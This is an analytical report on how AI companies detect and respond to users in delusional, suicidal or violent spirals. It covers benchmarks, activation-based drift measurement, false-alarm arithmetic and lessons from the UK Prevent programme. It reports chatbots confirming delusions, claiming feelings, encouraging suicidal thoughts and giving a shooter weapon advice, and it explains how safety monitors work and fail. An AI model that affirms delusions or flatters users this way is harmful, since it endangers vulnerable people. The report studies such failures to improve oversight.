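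OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That is reassuring for most people, but everyday chats seldom contain anything that would lead to a summary. There is still no test of how often ChatGPT becomes wrongly cautious with novelists, crime researchers and people who are merely furious. OpenAI also gave no figures on how early in a conversation the extra caution began.

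A different OpenAI alarm did poorly in an outside test. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and that no alert reached the parents. The new accounts had almost no history, so the test didn't cover gradual escalation, but explicit statements are easier to detect than escalation.

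OpenAI has since said that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. It announced this in a post of 30 October, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The report would be more useful if it included error rates for the summaries.

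The May announcement limits the summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and names biology and cybersecurity as areas that might follow. It does not include delusion itself. A user whose delusion leads to threats would be covered once the threats began. Brooks probably would not have had a safety summary during his three weeks, because he wrote about mathematics, patents and surveillance, and his suicidal thoughts came afterwards.

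## Monitoring the assistant's replies instead of the user

OpenAI's safety summaries record danger signs in what a user writes. In Brooks's case, a monitor that read only ChatGPT's replies would have found much more evidence of a problem. ChatGPT told him that the two of them had broken modern encryption, and it had no grounds for saying so, whatever his state of mind.

The company is responsible for what its assistant writes, but not for what a user believes. A reviewer also doesn't have to diagnose anyone to judge whether a reply endorses an impossible claim. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, since two people in very different states can write much the same thing. A mistaken flag also does less harm when the company only has to rewrite a reply.

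Companies can also test replies before they release a model. Morrin describes a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable.

The main weakness of this approach is that a user can get worse while every reply is sound. Suppose someone asks for help with a proof at two, four and six in the morning for a week, and the assistant correctly points out the errors each time. A reply monitor would flag nothing, though the user has barely slept. Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can occur without an unsafe reply, and adds that some of the highest-risk psychiatric patients say the least.

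### How recent models answer real spirals

*DelusionEval*, the benchmark Moore and colleagues built from donated logs, tests models on real users' messages. Its 677 excerpts, 589 of them distinct, come from 18 users and average about 19 messages. For each user message, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply for the behaviour the excerpt illustrates, one of 16 from the codebook. The researchers then discard the reply and return to the real transcript for the next test.

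They tested 16 models. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour for some of them:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Discourages self-harm | Discourages violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 | 16.0 |
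| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Moore and colleagues chose these excerpts because the original assistant had behaved badly in them, so comparing newer models with the first row exaggerates their improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers ran it again. The rerun is therefore a fairer baseline than the logs.

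Even against that baseline, GPT-5.4 did far better on delusions, but it was less reliable when describing its own nature. When one user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things," the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it has no feelings in the human sense, while GPT-5.4 said the user had made it feel what it means to be "the one who is reset".

Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before replying made no clear difference. A single safety score would be misleading, since Qwen3.5-9B, for example, seldom endorsed delusions but also almost never discouraged self-harm.

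Small gaps between models may not reflect real differences. In an earlier check on these 16 behaviours, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority about 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51. The figures for discouraging violence come from 20 excerpts and four users. Companies have released newer models since these tests, which may behave differently.

### The model and the product

The gap between GPT-4o's original and rerun replies may have a second cause. Moore and colleagues ran the models through an API, the interface that programmers use, while the people in the logs mostly used a chat product. Such a product adds the company's instructions and sometimes memories of earlier conversations, either of which can change the replies.

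*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ChatGPT's chat product with its API. The researchers ran 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and homemade science with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in both settings, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns. Kimi K2, another language model, played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two of the assistants rated the strength of four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion, in each reply on a scale from 1 to 3.

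ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the product, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the product. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse in the product than through the API. A company or an outside auditor therefore can't test through the API and apply a standard correction to estimate how a model behaves in the product.

Within the product, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-5. But ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

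Results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with those of an earlier benchmark, which had used the same opening messages in August. Through the API, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but the ratio had reversed in October under the same model name. A monitor that sampled live replies could detect a later change like this, but a test before release would not.

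The study was small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and route. The two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. The researchers used new accounts and temporary chats, so they didn't test the effect of memory.

### Whether replies get worse as conversations grow

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Only excerpts from long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so part of this rise may come from a different mix of excerpts.

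Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, looked for the same effect in conversations about extremism. They work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online radicalization, and they tested ten systems:

- general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama through Meta AI
- companions, which companies market for friendship or romance: Character.ai, Replika and Nomi
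- Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a platform that far-right extremists use

The topics were antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each topic, the analysts played a user who was curious, one who was already convinced and one who wanted to act. Two analysts held separate ten-prompt conversations for every combination, which gave 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies. They scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

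Across the nine mainstream systems, average risk rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. A score of 2 means mild engagement with the topic and no endorsement, so the typical last reply was still fairly harmless. The change varied widely between systems. Claude's score stayed the same, ChatGPT's rose by 0.3, Replika's by 0.8, and Nomi's by 1.5. Replika and Nomi, both companions, account for about half of the overall rise.

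The most harmful replies also came mainly from a few assistants. One in 30 mainstream replies scored 4 or more. Of these 54 replies, Nomi wrote 22, Gemini wrote 14, and ChatGPT and Claude wrote none. Arya scored 4 or more in 162 of its 180 replies, and its average score did not rise, probably because it was so high from the start.

The analysts may have caused some of the increase. They opened each conversation with the same two prompts but then adapted, with instructions to press harder when a system validated a harmful idea. A system that did so early therefore faced a tougher test afterwards.

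More worryingly, replies were no safer when the user was considering action. The average risk was 1.8 with the curious user, 1.6 with the convinced user and 1.7 with the user considering action. The last figure should have been clearly the lowest, because replies should become safer as the user gets closer to acting.

Longer conversations don't always lead to worse replies. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the history of a simulated conversation with a delusional user. Slashdot lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on.

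These findings may be compatible. Over the first 20 turns, warning signs accumulate and a good model can respond to them. Over the next few hundred messages, the same model may increasingly follow the conversation's established pattern. The ISD and Kirgis conversations were too short to test this.

In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. A cap is crude, but Jared Moore told Stanford HAI that chatbots otherwise have no way to slow down a spiralling conversation.

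### Why a model affirms what it can criticize

A model might reply badly because it fails to detect that the user is in trouble. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Lost in Delusion*. They used 40 reports of real cases to create 30 fictional people who believed that the chatbot was sentient, depended on it emotionally or thought they had a spiritual mission. A language model played each person for 16 turns, beginning with casual chat and ending with thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. In a matched set of conversations, the same person had the same distress but no delusion. The study included a total of 4,200 conversations with six models.

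GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and the three smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B) in 53 to 61 percent.

The smaller models could recognize distress when asked to assess it. In the last four turns, every model rated at least 88 percent of delusional messages as moderately distressed, close to the rate for messages without a delusion. But the smaller models often failed to act on that distress. In those turns, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help in 37.2 percent of its replies when there was no delusion and in only 8.3 percent when there was one. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was delusional.

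Accepting the user's premise seems to be part of the problem. In delusional conversations, models that had accepted the premise for several replies in a row were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, accepting the premise went with slightly more suggestions of help (0.26). Aquilina and colleagues hypothesize that each unchallenged claim makes the next one harder to challenge.

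*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests a similar explanation. Luthra had simulated delusional users talk with versions of Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen. In these conversations, the models affirmed claims that they correctly criticized when shown them alone. Models told to be honest pushed back somewhat, but they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the original line of conversation.

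Luthra's best guess is that the model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. This would fit Mehta and colleagues' data, in which the assistant's earlier replies strongly influenced its later ones. But Luthra didn't test this explanation, and ran most of the experiments on a single model.

Another possible cause is the user's persistence, which may be enough on its own. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeatedly made the same false statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, and some switched back and forth. A model may also treat a long conversation as fiction, as Qwen often did in its written reasoning, whereas a claim presented alone has no story around it.

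Earlier agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-5.4. After accounting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, Moore and colleagues estimated that each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. GPT-5.4 also endorsed delusions in only 1.2 percent of its replies, even though the replayed conversations were full of another model's agreement, so earlier agreement doesn't always lead a model to agree.

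A more direct test would keep the user's messages the same, replace the assistant's earlier agreement with neutral replies, and check whether the next reply changes.

If models do judge claims better in isolation, a company could, as a safeguard, send the user's central claim to a second copy of the model without the conversation and compare its answer with the first copy's reply before that reply is sent. Brooks's neutral question to Gemini worked similarly. The method would work less well for claims that make sense only in context.

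Asking the model to assess the user before replying is less promising. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulation, assessing distress first made replies less harmful in ordinary conversations, but the benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. The only approach that clearly reduced how often the open models confirmed delusions was checking for delusion and then drafting guidance for the reply. This approach depends on the model noticing the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of the messages without a delusion.

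When researchers had the model summarize the conversation before each reply, the odds that it would suggest help fell by about 39 percent. They think the model may have been rehearsing the delusion. The summaries were general, unlike OpenAI's notes about danger, but the result is a reason to test those notes carefully.

### Measuring drift inside the model

All of these methods assess finished text. A company can also examine activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used these activations to measure how far a model has moved from its default character as a helpful assistant. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

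They first had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and prophet, and then answer as itself. Averaging the activations for each role gave a list of numbers, or vector, for that role. The assistant axis is the difference between the default vector and the average of the role vectors:

a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here d is the vector for the default assistant and each r is the vector for one of the n roles. The position of a new reply along this axis is

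s = (h · a) / |a|

where h is the average of the reply's activations. A lower s means that the model has moved further from its default character.

Coding questions and practical requests kept the models close to their default. The models drifted when users disclosed strong emotions or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, both of which are common in delusional spirals. When the researchers pushed the activations far from the assistant end, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style, much like that of the assistants in many of the donated logs.

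In one long conversation, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its position on the axis fell over the conversation, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues then applied activation capping, which acts only when s falls below a chosen floor, τ. It adds just enough of the axis to bring the activations back to the floor:

h′ = h + (τ − s) × a / |a|

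If the floor is 5, capping raises a reply at 3 by 2 and leaves a reply at 6 unchanged. Capping reduced the harmful behaviour in that conversation, and across the study's tests it reduced harmful or bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

A monitor could calculate s while the model is writing, before the user sees anything. But drift is only a rough proxy for harm. A novelist who asks the model to play a ghost will also move it away from its default, and capping could make the ghost sound like a consultant. Missed harm may matter more than these false alarms. ChatGPT often acted as an eager business adviser to Brooks, discussing patents and suggesting whom to warn. A model can give terrible advice of that kind while staying close to its default character, so this measure might not detect it.

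### Real histories and simulated users

Replaying real conversations and simulating users have different strengths:

| | Replayed histories | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Written by real people | Written by a model under instructions |
| Effect of a reply on the user | Cannot appear | Can appear, if the instructions allow it |
| Comparison between assistants | Same history for each | Conversations diverge |
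| Harmless comparison group | Needs logs from unaffected users | Easy to create |

Replay is better for comparing two models' replies to the same message. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that frozen histories would have strengthened their comparison of prompting methods, because their simulated users reacted differently to each method.

Replay can't show whether a better reply on the first day would have prevented the messages on the tenth. It also puts a model into a situation it might never have created. GPT-5.4 has to continue conversations in which another assistant has claimed for hours to be conscious, and its reply may not reflect how it would behave if it had written the earlier replies itself.

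A simulated user can in principle respond to a better reply, but a study's design may prevent it. Aquilina and colleagues' simulated users became more distressed on a fixed schedule, whatever the assistant wrote, so their study can show whether an assistant responds well to a crisis but not whether it could have averted one.

Simulated users can also behave in ways that real people wouldn't. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while apparently still typing to ChatGPT. ChatGPT-5 responded positively and didn't question any of it.

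Researchers could combine the methods by replaying a real history up to a chosen message and letting a simulated user continue from there. They could check the simulated user by giving it the assistant's original reply and comparing its next message with the real person's. AI companies are in the best position to do this because they could replay whole conversations on their own systems. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20-message excerpts, partly because they had to remove personal details by hand.

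Companies would need to keep some of the histories out of training. Morrin warns that models trained on a fixed set of test prompts can learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere.

Neither method measures how conversations affect people. To measure this, Morrin proposes asking people after short conversations how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour.

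## Why most alarms are false when the harm is rare

Most of a monitor's alarms will be false if very few of the people it covers are in trouble, whether it reads the user's messages, the assistant's replies or both. How many are false depends on the monitor's error rates and on the base rate, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to estimate from their own traffic.

### Counting users and counting conversations

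For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, had outside experts review them, and estimated how much of ChatGPT's traffic matched:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
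| Unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can appear in several rows. In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes hints. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the October shares still held, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million showed signs of suicidal planning.

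OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when the condition is rare. A detector's own mistakes are part of any share it measures:

measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose the detector has a recall of 80 percent and wrongly flags 0.046 percent of harmless users. A true share of 0.03 percent would then produce a measured share of 0.07 percent. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates, so the true share could be well under half the reported one. It could also be higher than reported, since a person can be in serious trouble without typing anything that matches the definitions.

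*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations instead of users. Claude models rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. A conversation counted as severe reality distortion if Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076 percent, met this definition. In one group of these, users went from first suspicions to elaborate stories of organized stalking over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

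In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted or acted on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

The 0.076 and 0.07 percent figures are close by coincidence. Anthropic's figure describes how Claude behaved in single conversations, while OpenAI's describes how users seemed over a week. Neither measures escalating trajectories. Anthropic's figure also excludes conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, which probably removed many of the people planning violence.

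The check on Anthropic's ratings was also lenient. More than 95 percent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as agreement. If moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, a few such errors could noticeably inflate the measured rate of severe cases.

### A million users

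Suppose a monitor covers a million users, of whom 700 (0.07 percent) are in a psychotic or manic crisis. Its recall is 80 percent and its false positive rate is 1 percent.

- It catches 80 percent of the 700, which gives 560 true alarms and 140 missed cases.
- It flags 1 percent of the other 999,300, which gives 9,993 false alarms.
- Its precision is 560 / (560 + 9,993), or about 5 percent.

The same result is easier to follow in odds. Before the check, there is one real case for every 1,428 harmless users. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.80 / 0.01 = 80. Among flagged users, there is therefore one real case for about every 18 false alarms.

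A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it looks only at flagged users, has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It confirms 504 of the 560 real cases and only 200 of the 9,993 false ones, so precision rises to about 72 percent. But it misses the other 56 real cases, in addition to the 140 that the first check missed.

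With ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the first check would flag about 9.5 million people every week. After the second, about 633,000 would remain, including 180,000 false alarms. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 633,000, the company would need about 2,600 full-time reviewers.

The 1 percent false positive rate is an assumption, and a careful classifier can do better. Anthropic's system gave the severe rating for reality distortion to 0.076 percent of all conversations, so its false positive rate for that rating can't be much above 0.076 percent. With a false positive rate of 0.05 percent and the same recall, the monitor would raise 500 false alarms and 560 true ones, a precision of 53 percent after a single check.

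But recall usually falls when a detector gets stricter. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

A company could also raise the base rate by monitoring only some subjects. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion of some kind in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which make up around 40 percent of Claude's use. Skipping software would therefore remove many harmless conversations and miss few harmful ones. But a company that skipped all technical subjects would risk missing cases like Brooks's, whose conversation was about mathematics and cryptography.

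### Why checks of the same text share their mistakes

Anthropic's study used two stages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a validation test, the first stage kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem and discarded the others. This is a sensible way to save money, but both models read the same transcript.

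Precision rises to 72 percent only if the second check wrongly flags just 2 percent of the 9,993 people whom the first check wrongly flagged. These people are more likely than typical harmless users to be novelists, people describing a relative's psychosis, or people who really do have a stalker. If a novelist never mentions the novel, neither model can detect that the threats are fictional.

Suppose the second check flags 2 percent of all harmless users but half of those the first check wrongly flagged. Then 4,997 false alarms remain, and precision is about 9 percent. The second check is also more likely to flag the real cases the first check caught, because those are probably the more obvious ones. That helps recall, but even if the second check confirmed all 560 of them, precision would only be about 10 percent.

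A second check by a different company's model or a human reader might correct some careless errors, but it wouldn't supply a fact that is missing from the text. To find out how much the second check adds, a company would have to test it on the first check's false alarms. Its error rate on ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how many of those it would correct.

New information helps more. The assistant could ask the user whether a passage belongs to a story, or the monitor could wait for the next day's messages, although waiting is dangerous if the threat is immediate. User ratings are a poor substitute, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for distortion, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

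### Lethal violence

Killings are far rarer than psychosis. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in a million is on the way to killing someone, and that the two checks work as well for violence as they did above:

| Condition | Base rate | Precision after one check | Precision after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning | 0.15% | 11% | 84% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 5% | 72% |
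| Lethal violence (invented rate) | 0.0001% | 0.008% | 0.4% |

Even with fully independent checks, the monitor would flag about 278 harmless people for every future killer and miss 28 percent of the killers. A monitor could instead look for credible threats, which are more common and easier to label. Its precision would be higher, but only for detecting threats, and most people who make a threat don't kill anyone.

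### What extremist risk tools can predict

Counter-extremism professionals have worked with low base rates for years. Many use structured tools such as TRAP-18, ERG22+ and VERA-2R, in which a trained assessor works through a list of risk factors and then makes an overall judgment. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) searched for every study through 2021 that tested such tools with data. They found 20 studies, covering 1,106 people.

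In all 20, the researchers already knew who had become violent when they made their assessments, and they mostly worked from public material such as news reports. Clesle (2024), another review of these instruments, found that data on predictive validity were rarely available.

TRAP-18 separated known attackers from others fairly well, with a pooled correlation of 0.62, though the results varied widely between studies. If the two groups were equal in size and their scores followed bell curves, this correlation would roughly mean that a cut-off that caught 80 percent of attackers would also flag about 23 percent of the others. In a population with one terrorist in 10,000, the rate Klausen and colleagues estimated for American Muslims, about one flag in 2,900 would be correct. Assessors normally use the tool on people who have already caused concern, so the base rate among them is higher, but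 even at one in 100, only about 3 percent of flags would be correct.

Agreement between assessors is better documented. In research settings, Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found kappas between 0.76 and 0.93. One of the two field studies found lower kappas, from 0.47 to 0.80. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023) reports good to excellent agreement overall on Dutch terrorist offenders, with low reliability for six indicators. But the raters worked from the same judicial files, so they could agree and both be wrong if a file was misleading, as could two models reading one transcript. Because everyone in the sample had a terrorism conviction, the study can't be used to estimate a false positive rate, and neither can Klausen's timelines.

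Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues still recommend the tools as checklists for planning support. They advise against relying on them alone for important security decisions.

### Prevent, from referral to support

The British government's Prevent programme tries to find people before they become involved in terrorism. Since 2015, schools, health services, councils and other public bodies have had a legal duty to look for signs and refer people. Specialist police officers assess each referral and pass some to a Channel panel, a local group that can include social workers, teachers and health professionals. If the panel adopts a case, it can offer support such as mentoring or careers advice.

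STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, give these Home Office figures for the year to September 2025:

| Stage | Cases | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 10,293 | 100% |
| Panel discussion | 2,159 | 21% |
| Adoption by the panel | 1,810 | 18% |
| Consent to support | About 1,010 | 10% |

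The 18 percent doesn't measure Prevent's precision, because adoption records a panel's judgment about risk, and nobody can know what most of these people would otherwise have done. Referrals often come from people who know the person, such as teachers, so the base rate among people referred should be much higher than among a million strangers. The share adopted was 11 percent a year earlier, but a witness told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that a change in method makes recent figures somewhat different from older ones.

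Many of the doubtful referrals concern children. At least 53 percent of the people referred were under 18, and 393 referrals were for children aged ten or younger. The Children's Commissioner analysed 4,715 referrals of children from the year to March 2025 and found that 79 percent closed without progressing through the programme. Nearly three in five came from schools, colleges and other education settings, and the witness who spoke to MPs described teachers as "frightened of missing anything". At least 65 percent of the education referrals went back to those settings when they closed.

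Autism was recorded in 18 percent of all referrals, far above its share of the population. Some teachers may mistake an intense, unusual interest for extremism, and some autistic people may be easier for extremists to recruit. The figure can't distinguish between these explanations. In 56 percent of referrals, officials identified no ideology.

But some of the cases that officials closed were not false alarms. Axel Rudakubana's school referred him to Prevent three times, and officials closed the case each time because they saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. In the case of another killer, Ali Harbi Ali, detection worked but the response failed. According to the independent review *Lessons for Prevent*, officials adopted his case, but his mentoring tapered off soon after it began.

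Referrals rose by 39 percent in the year to September 2025, and the Home Office attributes part of the increase to greater awareness after Southport. An AI company might react similarly to a killing by one of its users, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and lower its threshold without improving its detector. A lower threshold catches more real cases, but nearly all the extra flags may be false.

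The government argues that early referral is worthwhile even when many cases go no further. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes a referral as a safeguarding measure that leaves no criminal record, and says that a programme meant to act early can't wait until an ideology has taken hold. Channel support is voluntary, and more than 6,000 people have received it since 2015. People whose cases don't belong in Prevent may get help from health or education services instead. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) quotes a recommendation to keep the programme open to people fascinated by extreme violence and improve the quality of referrals.

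This is a stronger defence of the support than of the referral, because consent comes only after the police have received a name and assessed the person. If a child's case closes in a week, the police have still assessed that child for terrorism risk, and the lack of a criminal record doesn't make that harmless.

The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, found evidence that Prevent has a positive effect on those who receive support. It also found that panels are discussing more borderline cases, which raises the risk that decisions will vary between areas. The office could not reach its usual verdict on value for money because it is inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. Prevent Watch, a campaign group, treats this as a finding of failure in *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective*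 (2026). That goes too far, because a programme aimed at a very rare event could work without anyone being able to prove it.

### How much error is tolerable

Acting on an alarm does more good than harm, on average, if

precision × benefit of a correct response > (1 − precision) × cost of a mistaken one

For the single check with 5 percent precision, this holds as long as a mistaken response does less than about one-eighteenth as much harm as a correct one does good. That condition seems easy to meet if the response is only a gentler reply. A novelist loses a few seconds when the assistant asks whether a passage is fiction, while someone in the first days of a manic episode might get a sceptical answer when it matters. On this view, a company that insisted on high precision before changing a reply would lose recall for almost no benefit.

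Some false alarms do more harm, though. A woman with a real stalker may ask an assistant whether she is imagining things, and a monitor could easily mistake her messages for a persecutory delusion. A reply that gently doubts her account could make her less likely to seek protection. At ChatGPT's size, a 1 percent false positive rate would also mean about nine million mistaken changes of tone a week, and some of the affected users would probably move to an assistant with fewer safeguards. Asking users a question is safer than correcting them because it does little harm when the alarm is false.

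Police involvement is much harder to justify. One argument for it is that a death is irreversible, while the harm from an unnecessary visit usually isn't. If every correct visit prevented a killing, there would be 278 mistaken visits for each death prevented, which might seem acceptable. But a visit may come too early to find anything or too late to help, and if only half of the correct visits prevented a killing, that number would rise to about 556.

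Those visits can be dangerous. Police shot and killed Alex Taylor during a crisis, and an officer who arrives expecting a killer may misread a frightened person's behaviour. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues list surveillance, stigma and unjustified repressive measures among the harms of overestimating risk. They also warn that underestimating it can lead to new victims, but at a precision of 0.4 percent, nearly all of the harm from police visits would fall on people who were never going to hurt anyone.

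## What is done after an alarm

After an alarm, a company's response can range from something only the user notices to giving the user's name to the police. The table lists the main responses from least to most intrusive. This is not the order in which they happen, since OpenAI's reviewers read a case before the company contacts a friend, a relative or the police.

| Response | Used by | Trigger | Who finds out |
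|---|---|---|---|
| More careful reply | ChatGPT | Warning signs in this chat or earlier ones | The user |
| Suggested break | ChatGPT | Extended use | The user |
| Ending the chat | ChatGPT (announced October 2026) | Signs of fixation on violence | The user |
| Notice to a chosen contact | ChatGPT | Serious concern about self-harm | Reviewers and the contact |
| Human review | OpenAI, Anthropic | Automated flag | Reviewers |
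| Ban | OpenAI | Breach of the rules on violence | Reviewers and the user |
| Police referral | OpenAI, Anthropic | Credible threat to other people | Reviewers and the police |

### A more careful reply

The fastest response to an alarm is for the model to change its own replies. ChatGPT can do this when it detects danger in the current chat or, through OpenAI's safety summaries, in earlier ones. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and injured six. Mother Jones (2026) cites chat logs in which the alleged shooter asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun, three minutes before the shooting began, and ChatGPT told him. No human reviewer could have stepped in that quickly, but the model could have refused to answer. There were grounds for refusing, because he had previously mentioned suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court and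 asked when the student union would be busiest.

A year later, the safeguards still had gaps. In early April 2026 the magazine's reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep an AR-15 rifle from jamming, and mentioned a plan to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT gave detailed tips and encouragement. A sport shooter could have sent the same message, so refusing everyone who asks would mostly affect harmless people. OpenAI has since chosen a blanket rule for one narrow subject, which doesn't depend on an alarm. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them.

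Refusing information does little for someone with a delusion, who mostly wants agreement. Contradicting the person may not help either. In *The modification of abnormal beliefs* (1973), Watts, Powell and Austin tried to change the beliefs of three patients with paranoid delusions without provoking resistance. They began with each patient's least firmly held beliefs and discussed the evidence without attacking the belief itself. They asked patients to consider another explanation without having to accept it, and encouraged them to voice the arguments against the belief. The delusions weakened, but the sample was too small to establish how often the method works.

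An assistant could use the same method. If a user writes that the water company's vans are following her and that one comes to her street every Tuesday, the assistant might ask when she first noticed them and what else could explain the visits. But the effect may be small even with a trained therapist. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015) pooled trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, which uses similar techniques, and found that delusions improved by only about a quarter of a standard deviation more than with usual care.

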